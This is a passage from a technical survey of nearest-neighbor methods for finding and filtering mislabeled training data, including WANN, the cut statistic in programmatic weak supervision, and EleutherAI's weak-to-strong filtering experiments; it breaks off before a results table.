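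The filter also did worse than some competitors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when errors followed fixed confusions between pairs of classes. This fits the theory of random flips. If all of a class's errors go to one other class, the correct label stops being the most common at 50% noise, a much lower level than when the errors are spread across many classes.

### A guarantee for errors that are far apart

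Bahri and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers any pattern of errors, including those of a weak model, as long as the wrong labels are far enough apart. They start with n uncorrupted examples from two classes and add a set C of corrupted ones. The key quantity, S₂(C), is the smallest distance between any two corrupted examples. The theorem applies when k is in the range

- at least K_l × (1/Δ²) × log²(1/δ) × log n
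- at most K_u × min(S₂(C)^D, Δ^(D/α)) × n

Here D is the number of dimensions, α describes how smooth the class probability η is, and K_l and K_u are constants that depend on the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote is correct at every point where η is at least Δ away from one half, meaning that it agrees with the given label exactly when that label is the better prediction.

As in the earlier bounds, k must be large enough to average out random variation and small enough to keep the neighbors similar. The new S₂(C) term also requires each neighborhood to be small enough to contain few corrupted examples.

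The researchers illustrated the role of distance with two overlapping clouds of points in two dimensions. They mixed 100 correctly labeled points with 100 mislabeled ones on a square grid, then varied the grid's spacing. A ten-neighbor vote became more accurate as the mislabeled points moved apart, although their number stayed the same.

The condition is very strict in practice. A single pair of near-duplicate images with wrong labels makes S₂(C) almost zero, even if the other errors are far apart. In ten dimensions, halving S₂(C) can lower the upper limit on k by a factor of about 1,000. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the clustered errors that a weak model tends to make. It also assumes a space that doesn't depend on the labels, but deep k-NN uses logits, which do. A network that has memorized a wrong label may place the image among examples of the wrong class, where the neighbors'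 vote will match the wrong label.

In *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2020) try to break this circle by replacing the labels after each round of training with those chosen by a neighbor vote on an intermediate layer. They then restart the network from its initial weights so that it loses what it has memorized, and train it again. One version lets only the examples with the lowest training loss vote, on the theory that networks learn correct labels first. Relabeling makes difficult images look easier than they are, because a vote can overrule their correct labels. Kong and colleagues found that a network trained only on the new labels soon stopped improving, so they kept the original labels in the training loss and reduced their weight over time.

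### Weighting labels by reliability

A classifier can give doubtful labels less weight instead of deciding whether to flag each one, as a detector must. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2024) does this with "weighted adaptive nearest neighbor" (WANN), which uses Euclidean distance between frozen DINOv2 embeddings.

For each training image, WANN takes a vote among the labels of the nearest 11 other images, then the nearest 13, 15 and so on up to 51, stopping when the winning label matches the image's own. If the first match occurs with k neighbors, the label's *reliability* is 1/k. If there is no match, the reliability is 1/51.

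To classify a new image, WANN finds the nearest training image and uses as many neighbors as that image needed. The neighborhood is therefore smaller near a reliable label than near a doubtful one. Each neighbor's vote counts in proportion to its reliability, so a minority can decide the result. Among 11 neighbors, two with the highest reliability (total weight 2/11, or 0.182) outvote nine with the lowest (9/51, or 0.176).

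Di Salvo and colleagues measured the accuracy of WANN's predictions, not how well it finds wrong labels. They compared WANN with an unweighted adaptive vote and with linear classifiers on the same embeddings. One classifier used the standard loss, and the others used thirteen alternative losses, most designed for noisy labels. The table shows test accuracy in percent. Each row includes only the best result from the thirteen alternatives.

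| Training labels | Standard linear | Best other linear | Unweighted vote | WANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human, 40% wrong | 93.2 | 98.3 | 95.3 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100, human, 40% wrong | 83.1 | 86.3 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images, symmetric, 60% | 68.4 | 85.3 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images, class-dependent, 30% | 88.8 | 93.4 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images, instance-dependent, 40% | 84.6 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

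With all 50,000 images, WANN beat the standard linear classifier but did worse than the best alternative. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, that standard classifier was also 2.5 points less accurate than the one Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues fitted to DINOv2 features. So these experiments give little reason to prefer neighbors to a well-chosen linear classifier on large datasets with good features.

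Neighbors were much more useful with only 50 images per class, especially when most labels were wrong, even though the linear classifiers had another 250 noisy examples for deciding when to stop training. WANN's weights added only about one point to the unweighted vote, so most of the advantage came from the neighbors and the embedding.

WANN also doesn't require choosing k in advance. On versions of CIFAR in which some classes had many more images than others, a vote of 11 neighbors generally did better when few labels were wrong, and a vote of 51 when many were. WANN stayed close to the better of the two without being given the noise rate.

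DermaMNIST, a set of about 7,000 training images of skin conditions in seven classes, is a harder test of the embedding because DINOv2 learned mostly from other kinds of pictures. With clean labels, the standard linear classifier reached 78.8% and WANN 73.1%. DINOv2's embedding seems to contain information about these conditions that a linear classifier can use but that has too little effect on the distances WANN relies on. When 40% of the labels had instance-dependent errors, WANN reached 67.5%, compared with 60.6% for the best linear classifier and 54.6% for the standard one. A neighbor vote can therefore be the better choice under heavy label noise, even when a linear classifier is more accurate with clean labels.

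Di Salvo and colleagues also used the reliability scores to change the distances. They discarded labels with the lowest score and applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the classes. This reduced the 1,024 coordinates to 9 for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. On noisy data, WANN was more accurate with the reduced coordinates than with the full embedding or with directions computed from all the labels. Many of the original coordinates may carry differences unrelated to the class, which would explain the improvement.

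### Using the shape of a neighborhood

WANN uses distance only to choose the neighbors. *Robust Classification under Noisy Labels* (Bozkurt and Ortega, 2025) uses both distance and direction. Its method starts from the nearest neighbors and removes redundant ones, such as an image that lies behind a closer image in the same direction. The remaining neighbors surround the example and are weighted by their similarity to it, with the weights adding up to 1.

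They tested several ways to score a training label with this structure or with larger clusters:

- **Neighbor weights.** Add up the weights of the neighbors with the same label. If three neighbors have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first agrees, the score is 0.6, whereas plain consistency is 1/3.
- **Diameter ratio.** Divide the greatest distance between any two selected neighbors by the same measure for neighbors selected only from the example's labeled class. A low ratio means that one must search a wider area to surround the example with its own label.
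- **Clusters within each label.** Divide the examples of each labeled class into clusters, and give a high score to an example close to a cluster with its own label.
- **Clusters that ignore labels.** Divide the whole dataset into clusters, then multiply the share of the example's label in the nearest cluster by a measure of how close that cluster is.

On CIFAR-10 and DermaMNIST, the diameter ratio worked best with clean or lightly corrupted labels, and all the scores from selected neighbors beat WANN at low noise. Clusters, which average over many more labels, worked better as noise increased. Weighting the final vote by distance helped at low noise and hurt at high noise.

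On DermaMNIST, clusters that ignored the labels did better at high noise than clusters computed within each label. Once many labels are wrong, a cluster of examples with the same label may contain several true classes. But ignoring labels works only if the embedding's main groups match the classes. The diameter ratio measures how far the same-label neighbors are from one another, so a tight group of them far from the example could make a wrong label look reliable.

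### Asking neighbors with trusted labels

In all these methods, the neighbors' labels may be wrong in the same way as the label being checked. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) avoids this by searching for neighbors only in a separate set of 1,000 examples with trusted labels. The method ranks the training examples by how consistent their labels are with those of these neighbors, then removes or relabels the lowest-ranked examples. It relabels an example only if more than 80% of its trusted neighbors agree on one class.

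Their experiments used text instead of images. Snippets contains web-search results on eight topics, and IMDb contains film reviews in two classes. They planted errors in 5%, 10% or 20% of labels, including *concentrated* errors, where they changed the labels of examples close to one another. The embeddings came from a BERT model fine-tuned on the noisy data or from Llama models without this fine-tuning. The table shows results with cosine similarity and 20% of labels wrong. Detection accuracy is the percentage of the lowest-ranked examples that had wrong labels, so a random ranking would score about 20.

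| Dataset and errors | Fine-tuned BERT | Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets, random | 93.1 | 71.4 |
| Snippets, concentrated | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| IMDb, random | 78.8 | 41.9 |
| IMDb, concentrated | 60.0 | 42.6 |

Trusted neighbors did not fully protect the fine-tuned model from concentrated errors. At 5% noise on Snippets, its detection accuracy was 85.3% for random errors but 47.6% for concentrated ones. Fine-tuning had probably moved whole groups of mislabeled examples toward the wrong class, where even their trusted neighbors' labels matched the wrong ones. Llama had not been trained on the labels, and in most settings it detected concentrated errors about as well as random ones.

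Dang and colleagues attribute the better results on Snippets to its larger number of classes. They argue that, in a well-trained network with N classes, similarity within a class is about N − 1 times the similarity between classes. Two datasets are too few to establish that more classes improve results, and SimiFeat usually scored lower with a hundred classes than with ten.

Better detection also didn't always lead to a better model. The researchers retrained BERT after either removing or relabeling the lowest-ranked 20% of examples. For concentrated errors on Snippets, removal raised test accuracy from 79.4% to 81.5%, and relabeling raised it to 83.4%. On IMDb, removal raised it from 86.0% to 87.8%, but relabeling lowered it to 84.7%.

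The Llama results on IMDb are the closest real counterpart to the film-review examples used earlier. Even with trusted labels on every neighbor, a strong pretrained model found wrong sentiment labels only about twice as often as a random ranking would. Detection accuracy for random errors rose from 35.0% with the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 41.9% with the 8-billion one. The much smaller fine-tuned BERT reached 78.8% because its training had made distance depend heavily on sentiment.

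## Experiments with labels written by rules

Rules, like weak models, tend to make clustered errors. A rule that labels every review containing "bad" as negative will mislabel "not bad at all" every time, and an embedding that groups similar wording will place those mislabeled reviews near each other.

### From keywords to training labels

In *programmatic weak supervision*, people write rules instead of labeling examples one by one. Each rule is a *labeling function*, a small program that reads an input and either returns a label or *abstains* (returns no label). *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) gives two example rules for sentiment. One returns "positive" if the text contains "good", the other returns "negative" if it contains "bad", and both abstain otherwise. A review with neither word gets no label, and a review with both gets two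 conflicting labels.

A *label model* combines the rules' outputs into one weak label per example. The simplest takes a majority vote of the rules that didn't abstain. Others estimate how accurate each rule is and give the better rules more weight, which is possible without any true labels. Suppose three rules label every review, half the reviews are positive, and each rule is equally accurate on both classes. If their errors are independent, rules with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree at a rate A that satisfies

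2A − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

The agreement rates of three pairs of rules give three equations, which is enough to find the accuracies of all three rules. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, assuming each rule is better than chance. But two rules that make the same mistakes agree too often, so they look more accurate than they are.

The weak labels then train an *end model*, usually a fine-tuned language model, which corresponds to the student in earlier sections.

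*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collects 22 datasets with rules of this kind. Five rules for IMDb film reviews together label 88% of the reviews, and the labels a rule gives are right about 70% of the time on average. Eight rules for Yelp reviews together label 83%, with an average accuracy of 73%.

### The cut statistic

Lang and colleagues add a step between the label model and the end model. They rank each weak label by how well it matches its neighbors' labels, then train the end model on only the top-ranked fraction, β. They rank by the *cut statistic*, which Muhlenbach, Lallich and Zighed introduced in 2004 to find mislabeled training examples. In *Comparison of two topological approaches for dealing with noisy labeling* (2015), Rico, Muhlenbach and colleagues report that this statistic and a related method found almost 90% of wrong labels while flagging fewer than 20% of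 correct ones. If 20% of labels were wrong, finding 90% of them while flagging 20% of the correct ones would mean that only 53% of the flagged labels were wrong.

The calculation starts from a graph:

1. Take every example with a weak label, and link two examples if either is among the other's K = 20 nearest neighbors in the embedding.
2. Give each link a weight w = 1/(1 + d), where d is the Euclidean distance between the two examples.
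3. Call a link *cut* if the two examples have different labels.
4. For each example, add up the weights of its cut links. Call the total J.

The next step compares J with what random labels would give. Let p be the share of all weak labels that are the same as the example's own. If the neighbors' labels were random draws from the dataset, each link would be cut with probability 1 − p. It would therefore add w(1 − p) to J on average, with a variance of w²p(1 − p). Summing over the example's links gives the mean and variance of J under random labels:

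μ = (1 − p) × Σw

σ² = p(1 − p) × Σw²

The cut statistic is then

Z = (J − μ)/σ

A low Z means that the example disagrees with its neighbors much less than it would by chance.

Take a review with five neighbors at distances of 0.25, 0.25, 1, 1 and 1.5. Their weights are 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 3, and the squared weights add up to 1.94. If only the farthest neighbor has a different label, J is 0.4. The review's neighborhood label consistency is 0.8, but its Z depends on how common its label is:

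| Share of the dataset with the review's label | μ | σ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.42 | −5.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.70 | −1.6 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.42 | +0.2 |

When 90% of labels are positive, four matching neighbors out of five are no evidence that a positive label is correct, because random labels would match slightly more often. For a negative label, which is rare, four matches are strong evidence. The raw share of matching neighbors is the same in both cases, so judging labels by it tends to favor the common class.

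Z also depends on how far away the disagreeing neighbor is. In the balanced case, if that neighbor were one of the two nearest instead of the farthest, consistency would still be 0.8, but Z would rise from −1.6 to −1.0.

The correction for unbalanced classes can go too far, because Z measures how surprising the agreement is, not how likely the label is to be right. Suppose again that 90% of labels are positive, and that every example has 20 equally distant neighbors. A positive label that matches all 20 has a Z of −1.5. A negative label that matches only five has a Z of −2.2, so it ranks as more trustworthy even though 15 of its 20 neighbors have the opposite label.

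Ranking each label separately, as SimiFeat-R does, avoids this problem. Lang and colleagues describe that option but use a single ranking for simplicity. Within one label, p is constant, so Z differs from raw agreement only through the distances and the number of links.

Their published code also counts each example as one of its own 20 neighbors. The link from an example to itself has a distance of 0, so its weight is 1, and it can never be cut. If the other 19 neighbors are at a distance of 9, each has a weight of 0.1, and the example's own label counts as much as ten of theirs. Anyone reusing the code should probably remove that link.

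### Results on seven text datasets

Lang and colleagues tested the method on seven text datasets from WRENCH, with five label models and two end models, BERT and RoBERTa, for a total of 70 combinations. They took the embeddings from the same pretrained model that they then fine-tuned as the end model, so the strong model was no more capable than the student. They first tuned the other training settings using all the weak labels, then tried β from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose the value with the best accuracy on a validation set with true labels.

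Selection raised mean test accuracy in 61 of the 70 combinations, left it unchanged in two, and lowered it by about a percentage point or less in seven. The average change over all 70 was a gain of 3.65 percentage points. The count of 61 is weaker evidence for selection than it may seem, because the options included β = 1, which uses all the labels. Selection could do worse than that only when the β that did best on the validation set did worse than β = 1 on the test set.

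The gains varied widely between datasets. For each dataset, the table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in percent with majority-vote labels and the average gain in points over all ten combinations.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | All labels | Selected labels | Average gain, ten combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Film review sentiment | 2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 1.8 |
| Yelp | Business review sentiment | 2 | 88.5 | 95.2 | 4.5 |
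| YouTube | Spam comments | 2 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 0.7 |
| TREC | Question type | 6 | 67.6 | 72.9 | 6.0 |
| SemEval | Relation between two entities | 9 | 85.8 | 92.1 | 8.9 |
| ChemProt | Relation between chemical and protein | 10 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 3.0 |
| AGNews | News topic | 4 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

TREC and SemEval account for nearly 60% of the total gain. The largest improvement, from 72.0% to 91.1%, was on SemEval with BERT and a label model called data programming. The average gain over the 60 combinations that don't involve SemEval is 2.8 points.

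Selection did not help with one very poor set of labels. With the FlyingSquid label model on SemEval, both end models scored 31.8% in every run, with or without selection, probably because they predicted the same class for every input.

Without a validation set for choosing β, keeping 60% of the weak labels gave the best median gain, 1.7 points. This figure is slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose 60% after seeing the results. They had also used true labels to tune the other settings, so the result doesn't show how well the method works without any true labels.

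Filtering the labels mattered more than the number of neighbors, K. On TREC, with majority-vote labels and RoBERTa, accuracy was 76.9% with 5 neighbors, 72.9% with 20 and 72.2% with 80, all well above the accuracy without filtering. Small neighborhoods may suit TREC because it has fewer than 5,000 training questions.

The method doesn't always need a pretrained embedding. On Census, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, Lang and colleagues measured distance using 13 ordinary features such as age and education. The F1 score of a linear end model rose with all five label models, for example from 50.7% to 58.0% with majority vote. The 13 features are relevant to income, so distances computed from them partly reflected differences in income. On text, the selected labels were more accurate when the embeddings came from a model trained on the same subject or task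 than when they came from a general one.

### Confidence instead of neighbors

Many label models also give a probability for each class, so one could simply keep the labels with the most confident probabilities. Lang and colleagues tested this by ranking examples by the entropy of those probabilities,

H = −Σ q × log q

where q is the probability of each class. Entropy is 0 when the label model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely.

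On Yelp, the cut statistic selected more accurate labels than entropy for all five label models. The difference was especially clear for majority vote, where the probability of each class is its share of the votes. If one rule labels a review positive and the rest abstain, the probability is 1 and the entropy is 0. If four rules label it positive and one labels it negative, the entropy is higher, although the positive label has more support. Entropy also gives the same score to every review with the same rule outputs. The cut statistic can separate these reviews because it uses the rest of the text.

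### How many true labels does this require?

The validation sets for the seven datasets contained more than 2,500 examples on average, which is a lot for a method meant to avoid hand labeling. Lang and colleagues therefore repeated the majority-vote tests with 100 random validation examples, which they used to choose both β and when to stop training. Selection gained an average of 2.9 points across the seven datasets and two end models, compared with 2.8 with the full validation sets, but it helped in 10 of 14 cases instead of 12. On IMDb with BERT, the gain fell from 3.5 points to 0.6.

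A hundred true labels can also be used as training data. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared several weak-supervision methods with fine-tuning directly on the truly labeled validation examples. On most classification tasks, direct fine-tuning needed only 10 to 20 true labels per class to match or beat COSINE, one of the best of these methods. With 50 per class, training on weak labels first and then on the true ones added less than 1% on six of eight datasets. Without true labels for choosing settings, none of the weak-supervision methods clearly improved on the weak labels.

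Zhu, Shen and colleagues didn't test the cut statistic, but their results suggest a stricter comparison, with a model trained on the validation examples. This would be a natural baseline because 100 validation examples provide about 50 per class on a two-class task, but Lang and colleagues don't report it.

Direct fine-tuning has less of an advantage on harder tasks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, confirmed that fewer than 200 true labels were enough to match weak supervision on four of six older benchmark tasks. On two harder datasets, they compared direct fine-tuning with training on weak labels and then on the same true labels. Direct fine-tuning needed more than 1,000 true labels to catch up on Banking77, which has 77 types of customer questions. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, where over 90% of examples belong to one class, it still hadn't caught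 up after using all 200 available true labels. Filtering weak labels is therefore probably most useful for tasks with many classes or rare ones, where a small set of true labels contains few examples of each.

### Precision and coverage

Dropping weak labels leaves less training data, so the remaining labels must be accurate enough to make up for it. In this literature, *precision* means the share of weak labels that are correct, not the share of a detector's flags that are correct. *Coverage* is the share of examples that have a weak label.

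Lang and colleagues describe the trade-off exactly for one special case, inspired by chest X-rays. The rules use a radiologist's note, and the end model uses only the X-ray. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the note and the X-ray are independent among patients with the same true diagnosis. The rules' mistakes then act like random label flips when the end model is trained.

Let α be the share of positive weak labels that are wrong, and γ the share of negative ones that are wrong, with α + γ below 1. The *balanced error* is the average of the error rates on the two classes. For any classifier, independence implies that

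balanced error on weak labels = (α + γ)/2 + (1 − α − γ) × balanced error on true labels

A classifier with a lower error on the weak labels therefore also has a lower error on the true ones, but wrong labels shrink the difference between classifiers by the factor 1 − α − γ. With n examples, the trained classifier's balanced error exceeds that of the best available classifier by at most about

1/(1 − α − γ) × √(V / (n × c × m))

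Here c is the coverage, m is the share of the rarer class among the weak labels, and V grows with the flexibility of the classifiers and the confidence required. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

Keeping only a share β of the weak labels multiplies the square root by 1/√β, which is 1.29 for β = 0.6. If 30% of each class's weak labels are wrong, the filter then improves the bound only if it reduces that error rate to below about 24%. If just 10% are wrong, keeping 60% can't improve the bound even if every remaining label is right. The bound also gets worse if the filter keeps mostly one class, and more than doubles if the rarer class falls from 50% of the labels to 10%. Lang and colleagues found that accuracy fell at very low values of β, which they attribute to overfitting and unbalanced classes.

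Better rules can avoid part of the trade-off. Zhang, Cai and colleagues rewrote the rules for ChemProt with help from a doctoral student in neuroscience. Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, but precision rose from 55% to 63%. The share of all examples with a correct weak label therefore rose from about 47% to 51%. A filter can't raise this share, because it can only remove labels.

The independence assumption rarely holds for text. Keyword rules and the end model take the same review as input, so the end model also receives the words that mislead a rule. Two years later, the same three researchers introduced expansion to explain how student models correct errors that depend on the input. Theorem 1 shows why fewer but better labels can help, but it doesn't predict the results on film reviews.

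The theorem requires the selected examples to be independent of one another, but they are not, because the cut statistic scores each label using the other labels. To fix this, Lang and colleagues split the data in half. They take each example from one half, add it alone to the other half, score it there, and keep it if its score is below a threshold set by that other half. The theorem applies to this version, but the experiments used the simpler method of scoring all the data together.

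### Does selection keep only the easy examples?

Like Wilson's editing, the cut statistic tends to drop examples near the boundary between classes, so it may leave mainly easy ones. Lang and colleagues reply that rule-labeled data are already biased, since keyword rules label only reviews that contain the keywords. That is true, but it doesn't show that a second bias is harmless. Accuracy usually rose on unfiltered test sets, which is better evidence. Accuracy can still fall on particular kinds of input when the average rises, and Lang and colleagues recommend checking subgroups separately where mistakes would be serious.

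Dropping labels is at least more cautious than replacing them. If most of the weak labels near the boundary are wrong, replacing them by a neighbor vote will spread the errors, whereas a filter leaves those examples out.

### Could the end model correct the labels itself?

The end model starts from the same representation that the cut statistic uses, so it might correct the same errors without a filter. Zhu, Shen and colleagues found that early in training on weak labels alone, RoBERTa's predictions agreed more with the true labels than with the weak ones, but they later drifted toward the weak labels. Versions pretrained on far less text learned the weak labels sooner and struggled to be more accurate than them at any stage. Pretraining therefore gives the end model some resistance to the rules' errors, but this resistance fades as training continues.

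Lang and colleagues' baseline already used this resistance, because they chose when to stop training with true validation labels. Selection still added 3.65 points on average, so it must have removed some errors that the end model would otherwise have learned.

COSINE, a more elaborate method, trains the end model in several rounds, using the model's own confident predictions as labels, including for examples that no rule covers. Going by its published results, COSINE was more accurate than one round of training on labels selected by the cut statistic in 44 of the same 70 combinations, less accurate in 24 and equally accurate in two.

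The two approaches can also work together. Lang and colleagues added the cut statistic to ASTRA, another method that trains in rounds. ASTRA also uses a small set of true labels. They kept 60% of the labels in the first round and 10 percentage points more in each later round, without tuning these shares. Accuracy rose in five of six tests. With the smallest set of true labels, it rose from 82.7% to 91.1% on SemEval and from 65.6% to 67.4% on TREC. The exception was TREC with the largest set, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.5%.

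## Experiments with labels from a weaker language model

Filtering by nearest neighbors (k-NN filtering) usually helped with labels generated by rules. But in the most direct test on labels from a weak language model, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that k-NN filtering did worse overall than training the strong model on all the weak labels.

### One pair of models, 21 datasets

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The researchers started with 25 language datasets, most of them from Burns and colleagues, and excluded four on which the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored almost perfectly. They measured performance by *ROC AUC*, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Plain weak-to-strong training had a positive PGR on all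 21 remaining datasets.

The weak labels were probabilities, so they included the supervisor's confidence. The researchers chose when to stop training by checking the student against held-out weak labels, so the student's training used no true labels. By default, the student's target was the average of the weak label and the student's own current prediction, with that prediction first rounded to yes or no. This lets a confident student partly override its supervisor. The averaged target gave better scores than the weak labels alone on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence of a real benefit.

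For the neighbor tests, the researchers took activations from layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers, before any training on the weak labels. Their k-NN probe predicts an example's label from the weak labels of its 50 nearest neighbors. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to the same activations and weak labels. They used each probe in three ways:

1. Predict the test labels directly, with no student.
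2. Drop the 10% of training examples whose weak labels disagree most with the probe, then train the student on the rest.
3. Replace every weak label with the probe's prediction, then train the student on the new labels.

### TopoFilter

The researchers also tried a filter that looks at larger groups of examples. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise*, introduced it for image classifiers. TopoFilter selects examples in four steps:

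1. Link two examples if either is among the other's k nearest neighbors.
2. Remove every link between examples with different labels.
3. For each label, keep the largest connected group, meaning the largest set of examples that chains of links join together. Drop all the others.
4. Find each remaining example's k nearest neighbors among all the remaining examples. Keep the example only if at least a share ζ of them have its label.

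The third step can catch errors that a vote misses, such as those in the cluster of 50 sarcastic reviews that a weak model labels positive. TopoFilter drops the whole cluster if no link connects it to the main body of positive reviews. But it would also drop a correctly labeled group, such as negative reviews of westerns, if no link connected it to the main body of negative reviews.

One link to the rest is enough to keep a group from being removed, so a larger k makes the third step more lenient. Wu and colleagues used 4 neighbors there and 32 in the fourth step, while EleutherAI used 50 in both. With 50 neighbors, each of the 50 sarcastic reviews has at least one neighbor outside the group, and if any of those outside neighbors is labeled positive, it could connect the group to the rest. Wu and colleagues found that k made little difference over a wide range, but they tested this with random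 label flips, which don't create mislabeled groups of this kind.

Their theory also assumes random flips. With two classes and flip rates below one half, they prove that the selected labels are more accurate than the original ones, given enough data, when

ζ > (1 + |τ₊ − τ₋|)/2

With rates of 0.4 and 0.1, this limit is 0.65, the same as the corrected threshold in Robust k-NN. The proof also requires the clear-cut examples of each class to form one connected region, which fails when a class has several separate clusters. A weak model's errors can violate the first assumption.

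In the original method, the network trains on the selected examples, and the filter then selects again using the network's improved features. On CIFAR-10 with 60% of labels flipped at random, test accuracy was 73.7% without a filter, 78.7% with the first three steps and 80.5% with all four. TopoFilter also helped with real errors, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 74.1% on photographs from shopping websites, where about 38% of the labels are wrong. EleutherAI instead filtered the data before training the student, so the selection could not improve along with the features.

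### Worse than using all the labels

All three uses of the probes performed poorly compared with plain weak-to-strong training. The probes occasionally beat the student, but they did badly on many datasets, and some PGRs were too low to fit on EleutherAI's chart. TopoFilter didn't help consistently either. Trying other layers and other values of k didn't clearly improve the results. The researchers published charts for each dataset but no table or average, so it's unclear how far the methods typically fell short.

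TopoFilter's results are also not fully comparable with the other filters' results. The researchers adjusted ζ so that TopoFilter would drop 10% of the examples, but on seven datasets the third step alone had already dropped more than that. The examples dropped in that step could have wrong labels and lie on the far side of a clear boundary, or they could have correct labels and belong to an isolated topic.

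### Does the student already make the corrections?

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks. This would fit the result of another of its experiments, in which the researchers used the trained student to relabel its training set, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated this once. The new labels should be better than the weak ones wherever the student has outperformed its supervisor on the training set, but the fresh copies were not consistently better than the first student.

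Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show how this can happen in theory. Like Xue and colleagues, they study linear students, which inherit only the errors they can represent. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 when it can't represent the largest part of their error and 6 when it can.

If the student already removes the errors that its neighbors would expose, a neighbor filter has nothing to add.

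This explains why a filter might not help, but not why it would make the students worse. Dropping a random 10% of the examples would normally have little effect on performance. If the students trained on filtered data were really worse, the filters probably removed examples that were more useful than average, such as difficult ones with correct labels. Comparing the filters with random removal would test this, but EleutherAI describes no such comparison.

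### Clustered errors, poor distances or the wrong cut-off

Clustered errors could produce such a loss, because filtering removes the few correct labels in a mostly mislabeled group and relabeling overwrites them. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) describes a similar pattern in graph data, where a language model's labels for one class can be reliable in some regions and unreliable in others. Its method estimates reliability for each cluster and class, then adjusts how confident a prediction must be before it becomes a new training label. The pattern makes clustered errors plausible in general, but it doesn't show how Qwen's errors are arranged in Llama's activations.

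Examples with the same true label may also not be close together in Llama's activation space. The logistic regression partly tests this, because it can use a single informative direction that has little effect on distance. If distance were the only problem, logistic regression should have worked well where k-NN failed, but it also did badly on many datasets.

Distance may still be part of the problem. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was poor at finding wrong sentiment labels even with trusted neighbors. Both probes are also at a disadvantage to the student because they must use the activations as they are, while fine-tuning can change them. Burns and colleagues found a ten-point gap between linear probes and full fine-tuning even with true labels, so replacing the weak labels with a probe's predictions could easily make them worse.

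Dropping a fixed 10% of the examples is a poor choice for some datasets. If 30% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect filter leaves 22% of the remaining labels wrong. If only 60% of the dropped labels are wrong, 27% of the remaining ones are. And if 5% of the labels are wrong, at least half of the dropped ones are right. But relabeling also failed, though it keeps every example, so the cut-off can't be the whole explanation.

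The experiments therefore show that neither distance nor the cut-off accounts for all the failures. They don't reveal whether the student was already making the corrections or the filters were removing the wrong labels. These are benchmark datasets with true labels, so researchers could check directly:

| Explanation | What the true labels would show |
|---|---|
| The student already makes the corrections | Most dropped labels are wrong, but the plain student gets those examples right |
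| The weak model's errors cluster | Neighbors usually share a true class, but many dropped labels are right |
| The activations don't reflect the concept | Neighbors often belong to different true classes |
| 10% is the wrong share | Dropping a different share gives a better student |

More than one of these could be true, and the answer may differ between datasets.

Some true labels are needed even to tell whether weak supervision helps. Li and Cai give an example in which the inputs, the weak labels and the student's predictions are identical under two possible truths. Under one, the student's squared error is 4.25 and its supervisor's is 3.25, so training on the weak labels increased the error. Under the other, the errors are 8.25 and 11.25, so training reduced it. A neighbor score uses only the inputs, the weak labels and the strong model, so it can't distinguish the two cases without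 a further assumption about how the true labels are arranged.

### Why might rule labels be easier to filter?

In the rule-label experiments, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag used true labels to choose how much data to drop and when to stop training. EleutherAI used a fixed cut-off and only weak labels to decide when to stop training.

The student models also differed. BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller than Llama 3 8B and may correct fewer errors on their own. Llama's training target also included its own predictions, which partly serves the same purpose as filtering.

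The source of the label errors may matter most. A keyword rule ignores nearly all of a review, so an embedding can draw on evidence the rule didn't use, whereas a small language model has already used the whole text. If both models learned similar features from similar pretraining data, inputs that confuse the small model in the same way may lie close together in the large model's embedding space. This is plausible but untested. A fair test would apply the same filter to both kinds of labels, with the same dataset and student model.

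Part of the difference could also come from the metric. The rule-label experiments mostly reported accuracy, while ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a supervisor randomly mislabels 40% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones. The formula for η̂ shows that a review more likely to be positive is still more likely to be labeled positive, so the best ordering of the reviews doesn't change, but many reviews end up on the wrong side of the threshold. A filter that fixed this bias could improve accuracy a lot and leave the AUC almost unchanged. With enough data, the only errors that still damage the AUC are those that depend on the input, which are also the most likely to cluster.

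### Learning when to trust the teacher

A filter can work very well on a weak model's labels if it learns from true labels for other questions. The trust network of Uzunoğlu and colleagues takes the weak teacher's last-layer hidden state at the final token of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The researchers train the network on the teacher's answers to questions from a labeled dataset, each marked right or wrong. They then use it to score the teacher's answers to new questions and train the student only on the highest-scoring answers.

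The table shows the student's accuracy in percent. The "most confident" labels are the ones the teacher gave the highest probability. Each column uses the same number of training examples.

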